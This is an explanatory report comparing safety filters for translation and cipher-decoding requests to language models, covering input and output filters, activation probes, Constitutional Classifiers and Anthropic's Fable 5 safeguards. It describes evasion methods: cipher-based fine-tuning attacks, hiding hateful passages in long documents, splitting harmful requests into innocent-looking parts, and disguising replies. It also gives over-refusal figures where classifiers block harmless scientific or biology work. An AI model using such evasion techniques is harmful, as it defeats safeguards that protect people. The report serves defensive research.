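Scoring only the answer has the same drawback as HARC's readings from the reply, because it does not show whether harmful content came from the user or the model. A scorer would also need to see the supplied material to penalise only what the model added.

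GPT-5.2, released after OpenAI had adopted safe completions for GPT-5, still often produced harmful output when Chu and colleagues asked it to extend harmful texts. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 the same way, that training did not reliably stop it from adding harmful material to text the user supplied.

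## Whether outside filters detect the harm

Developers can also screen requests with separate filters, which do not depend on how well the model's own safety training covers translation or decoding. Competing objectives are less of a problem for a filter because its purpose is not to help the user. Mismatched generalization can still affect it, because a filter trained on plain English may be unable to decode a cipher. Detection also depends on which part of an exchange the filter receives, since the input and output of a transformation request can look very different.

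### What each kind of filter can read

Besides input and output filters, developers can use an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the request, or a monitor that reads the model's activations. The table shows the information available to each for three kinds of request.

| Monitor | Translate an English text into French | Decode a text in cipher | Decode a question and answer it in cipher |
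|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The English text | The cipher, which it may not be able to read | The enciphered question |
| Output filter | The French text | The decoded text | The enciphered answer |
| Exchange classifier | Both texts | The cipher and the decoded text | The enciphered question and answer |
| Activation monitor | The model's internal representation of the text | The model's representation of whatever it manages to decode | The model's representation of the question and answer |

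The filter that works best in the language used is the most likely to detect harm in an ordinary translation. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. If a request uses a cipher but the reply is in plain language, an output filter is more likely to detect the harm than an input filter, because the model has already decoded the text.

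An output filter reads only the model's answer, so it can't distinguish a threat the model composed from one the user supplied for translation. Of the three filters that read text, only an exchange classifier has the information to apply OpenAI's rule on transformations, because it reads both the user's text and the model's answer. It would have to learn to check whether the answer adds detail to what the user supplied.

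### Harmful content and harmful purpose

A content moderator and an abuser may paste in the same threatening letter and ask for a translation. A perfect detector of harmful content would flag both requests. Given only the text, none of the monitors in the table could flag the abuser's request without also flagging the moderator's.

Some filters consider the context within a text. Microsoft's filter rates text at one of four severity levels, from safe to high. A slur in a dictionary or in a direct quotation by a news outlet counts as low, while propaganda that calls for violence against a group counts as high. This helps a scholar who pastes in a whole article, but a moderator often has only the abusive message, without surrounding text.

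Microsoft also lets some customers change the filter settings, separately for prompts and replies. A moderation company could then use looser settings than a school. The settings would be based on the customer's purpose, so nobody would have to guess the purpose of each message.

### Screening encoded text

Maskey, Dras and Naseem tested outside safeguards as well as the models themselves. GPT-4o had decoded harmful text almost as accurately as harmless text, so they added six safeguards to it, one at a time, and repeated the test on the four easy codes.

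Two of the safeguards, the perplexity filter and re-tokenization, don't examine meaning. The filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as a string of scrambled letters. Re-tokenization splits the input into smaller pieces to try to break up harmful instructions. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, screened the input in one test and the output in another. Self-reminder adds to the prompt an instruction to behave safely, and self-examination has GPT-4o check its own reply. The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o recovered exactly, and the gaps between harmless and harmful texts.

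| Safeguard | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses | Instruction gap | Response gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Re-tokenization | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| Llama Guard on the input | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Self-reminder | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
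| Self-examination | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard on the output | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Screening the input with Llama Guard made almost no difference. The instruction gap was 0.07 with the filter and 0.06 without it, so Llama Guard apparently could not decipher the encoded text. The perplexity filter responded to the text's appearance. It cut GPT-4o's score on harmless letter-shift texts from 0.90 to 0.10 but did not affect Morse code messages, harmful or harmless.

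GPT-4o recovered 48% of the harmful responses with re-tokenization and 47% without it. The negative response gap came from worse decoding of harmless text, though Maskey and colleagues take it to mean that re-tokenization made harmful responses easier to produce.

Screening the output worked much better. With the letter shift, running Llama Guard on the output left GPT-4o's score on harmless texts at 0.91 and reduced its score on harmful instructions to 0.07. With self-examination, the corresponding scores were 0.94 and 0.10. Llama Guard had missed the harm in the cipher but could identify it once GPT-4o had put the text into plain English.

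Neither safeguard made GPT-4o noticeably worse at decoding harmless texts. Maskey and colleagues still count both as causing over-refusal, because they want a model to decode harmful questions. By that standard, Llama Guard on the output blocked slightly more of the questions it should have allowed than of the harmful responses it should have blocked.

The harmless texts were mostly quotations, headlines and similar passages, so the test doesn't show how often the safeguards would block an innocent message with alarming words in it, such as a coded line from a murder mystery.

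Maskey and colleagues conclude that an input check would need to understand encoded text as well as the main model does, which is close to what Wei and colleagues called safety-capability parity. They suggest training a small model to decode text by learning from the larger one. A developer could then use the small model to warn the main model about a request before it replies.

### Harmful passages in long documents

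Length can also be a problem for an input filter, even when the text is in plain language. Chu and colleagues tested four filters (three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API) on requests to translate their 94 hateful texts. Two people judged whether each final response was harmful, so the results reflect both what the filter missed and what the model then translated.

The filters stopped nearly all of the hateful texts when each was submitted alone. They caught fewer when the text was part of a longer, otherwise harmless document. Llama Guard 3 then let most of the hateful texts through, judging by results from the models that rarely refused, while the Moderation API let through about one in twenty.

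The filters regained much of their effectiveness when Chu and colleagues had them inspect each document in segments. No model translated more than about 3% of the hateful texts with Llama Guard 3 in place, and none translated more than about 1% with the Moderation API. The two older versions of Llama Guard improved less.

The comparison favours the Moderation API because Chu and colleagues had used it to choose the texts, so the collection already excluded hateful texts that the API tended to miss. On the model responses that people had labelled, Llama Guard 3 was almost as accurate as the API, so Llama Guard 3's weakness with long documents may not extend to short ones.

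Inspecting segments probably has a cost that the experiment did not measure, because none of the documents was wholly harmless. Each segment gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of 20 segments about 18% of the time:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Splitting a text into segments can also remove the context that makes a passage acceptable. A history book may quote a racist speech on one page and condemn it on the next, and a filter that reads only the first page will miss the condemnation. To avoid this, a system could check segments for suspicious passages and then have a stronger classifier read those passages in context.

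### Monitors that read activations

If a model can decode a message, its activations may carry information about the meaning that an outside filter can't get from the text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested this in fine-tuning services, where customers train their own copy of a company's model. A customer could teach the model a private cipher and then send it harmful requests that ordinary filters can't read.

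The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, some for ordinary purposes and some to use ciphers. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a probability of harm from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The probe used only one layer's activation at the last token of the input. The test included some ciphers that the probe had not been trained on.

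They compared the probe with three other monitors: a Claude Sonnet model that no customer had altered, the fine-tuned model itself judging its own input, and OpenAI's Moderation API. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the tests.

| Monitor | Harmful requests in cipher that it caught | Accuracy on models with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 96.8% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
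| Fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| Moderation API | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |

The Moderation API did worst in this test because the harmful texts were in cipher. It did best in Chu and colleagues' test, where they were in plain language. Claude Sonnet was instructed to watch for coded messages but still missed more than half of the requests in one format that hid them in ordinary-looking text. Asking the fine-tuned model to judge its own input carries another risk, because the customer controls its training and could teach it to give the wrong verdict.

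The cipher tests contained only harmful requests, so the probe's high scores can't show whether it detected harm or merely the use of a cipher. A monitor that flagged everything in cipher would have caught 100% of those requests. The researchers did not define what harmless use of the cipher-trained models would be. Flagging all cipher text may be acceptable for a fine-tuning service, where few honest customers teach a model a secret code, but it would be a serious fault in a general assistant.

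In a further experiment, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it greatly. The researchers infer that the probe learned a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher. The same improvement could occur if it had learned to recognise enciphered text, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

They also found that harmful requests could be identified from many unrelated directions in the activations. After they removed the most informative direction, the next one still worked, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect for about the first 100. A defence that monitors or adjusts only one direction might therefore miss some harm. They did not test attackers who knew about the probe and tried to avoid it.

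Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard, which also reads activations, flagged fewer harmful requests than the model itself refused. This is another reason for caution, since a probe can be very accurate on the kinds of request it was trained on and much less accurate on others.

### Why a good filter can still be wrong most of the time

Even an accurate filter produces many false flags when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The filter would flag 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones.

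| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The filter flags 20,930 requests, and only 950 of them are harmful. The share of flags that are correct is:

950 ÷ (950 + 19,980) ≈ 4.5%

The filter flags about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. Lowering the rate of false flags helps far more than catching the last few harmful requests. If the filter caught all 1,000, the share of its flags that were correct would rise only to 4.8%. If it still caught 950 but wrongly flagged just 0.05% of harmless requests, it would raise about 500 false flags, and 66% of all its flags would be correct.

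A second filter can achieve something similar. Suppose it has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and checks only the 20,930 requests that the first one flagged. It would flag about 903 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones, so 69% of the final flags would be correct. The service would miss about 47 more harmful requests, but it would run the second filter on only 2% of its traffic. In practice, two filters often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

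These figures don't distinguish harmful content from harmful intent, and a filter's accuracy depends on which one it is meant to detect. If 1,000 moderators each submit a hateful message for translation and a filter flags 950 of them, it is 95% accurate at detecting harmful content, but all 950 flags are wrong as judgments of whether the user means harm.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how its filters balance detection, false flags and running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier to check the input and another to check the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The list allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most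 dangerous chemical weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Later testing showed that checking a request and its reply separately can miss harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of jailbreak that exploited this weakness. One breaks up a harmful request so that no part of the input looks dangerous, and the other has the model disguise its reply so that it looks harmless when read without the request. Both resemble decode-and-answer requests. The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one example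 and to 49% in another.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier. It used more compute, so they first screened exchanges with a classifier that used less and sent on only those it flagged. In the final version, a linear probe does this first check, using activations that the protected model has already computed.

The probe needs very little computation. For an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier. The probe reads each token as the model produces it. They trained it on the average of 16 consecutive readings so that it would not react to a single odd word. If 15 readings are −2 and one is 8, the average is about −1.4, which is still on the harmless side of zero.

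When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the two works better than using either alone, partly because they make different mistakes. For example, the probe tended to flag more harmless scientific requests.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. The table compares the four systems they tested, with compute shown relative to the separate input and output classifiers.

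| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to measure. The improvement in detection is less certain because the vulnerability rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. Testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the two-stage system's rate, the expected number would have been 1.7, so the result is only weak evidence that the final system is safer. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

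No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on all eight questions and gave at least half the detail of an unprotected model. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The refusal rates come from a trial on real traffic. For the final system, the trial ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests. Out of a million requests, that would be about 55,000 closer checks and 500 refusals.

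Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, which would include any harmful ones. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the refusal rate fell by about a third in the closest comparison.

None of these tests has separate results for translation or decoding, and the classifiers cover only a narrow set of weapons. A hateful letter would pass because its subject is outside their rules. A request to translate detailed weapon instructions would probably trigger them, since they label the whole exchange as harmful or harmless. For material that dangerous, Anthropic may well want to block the translation no matter who wrote the original.

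### The safeguards on Claude Fable

Anthropic uses stricter filters on its most capable public models. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* by the research firm Forrester.

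Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests near the boundary, and some jailbreaks that get past the classifier succeed only on the low-risk requests inside the margin. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked that technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones.

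The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the same research can be used for medicine or a weapons programme. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood-pressure drug captopril. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology still triggered the classifier.

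When a harmless request is flagged by mistake, passing it to a weaker model disrupts the user less than refusing it. A student who wants a biology article translated would hardly notice, because the weaker model can translate it too. For the same reason, this arrangement does little to prevent harm that a weaker model can also do. It is meant to withhold abilities that only the strongest model has. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks similarly gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. OpenAI makes a comparable argument for allowing models to translate harmful text.

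In cybersecurity, the task is sometimes a clue to the user's purpose. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Reverse engineering of malware, which can involve decoding a disguised program, is benign because defenders need to know what the program does. The opposite task, disguising a program so that security software misses it, is prohibited, and attackers gain much more from it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques.

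Tasks in the high-risk group, such as testing a company's defences by breaking into them, don't show whether a request is legitimate. Anthropic says that depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It planned to block these requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

Later versions kept this approach. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it was better at cybersecurity, though its classifiers produced fewer false flags than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

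Verification gives a company information about a user's purpose that no filter can get from the text alone. It suits hospitals and security firms better than individuals. A person who needs a threatening letter translated, for example, has no organisation to apply through and may not be able to wait for approval. Verification also can't rule out a dishonest employee.
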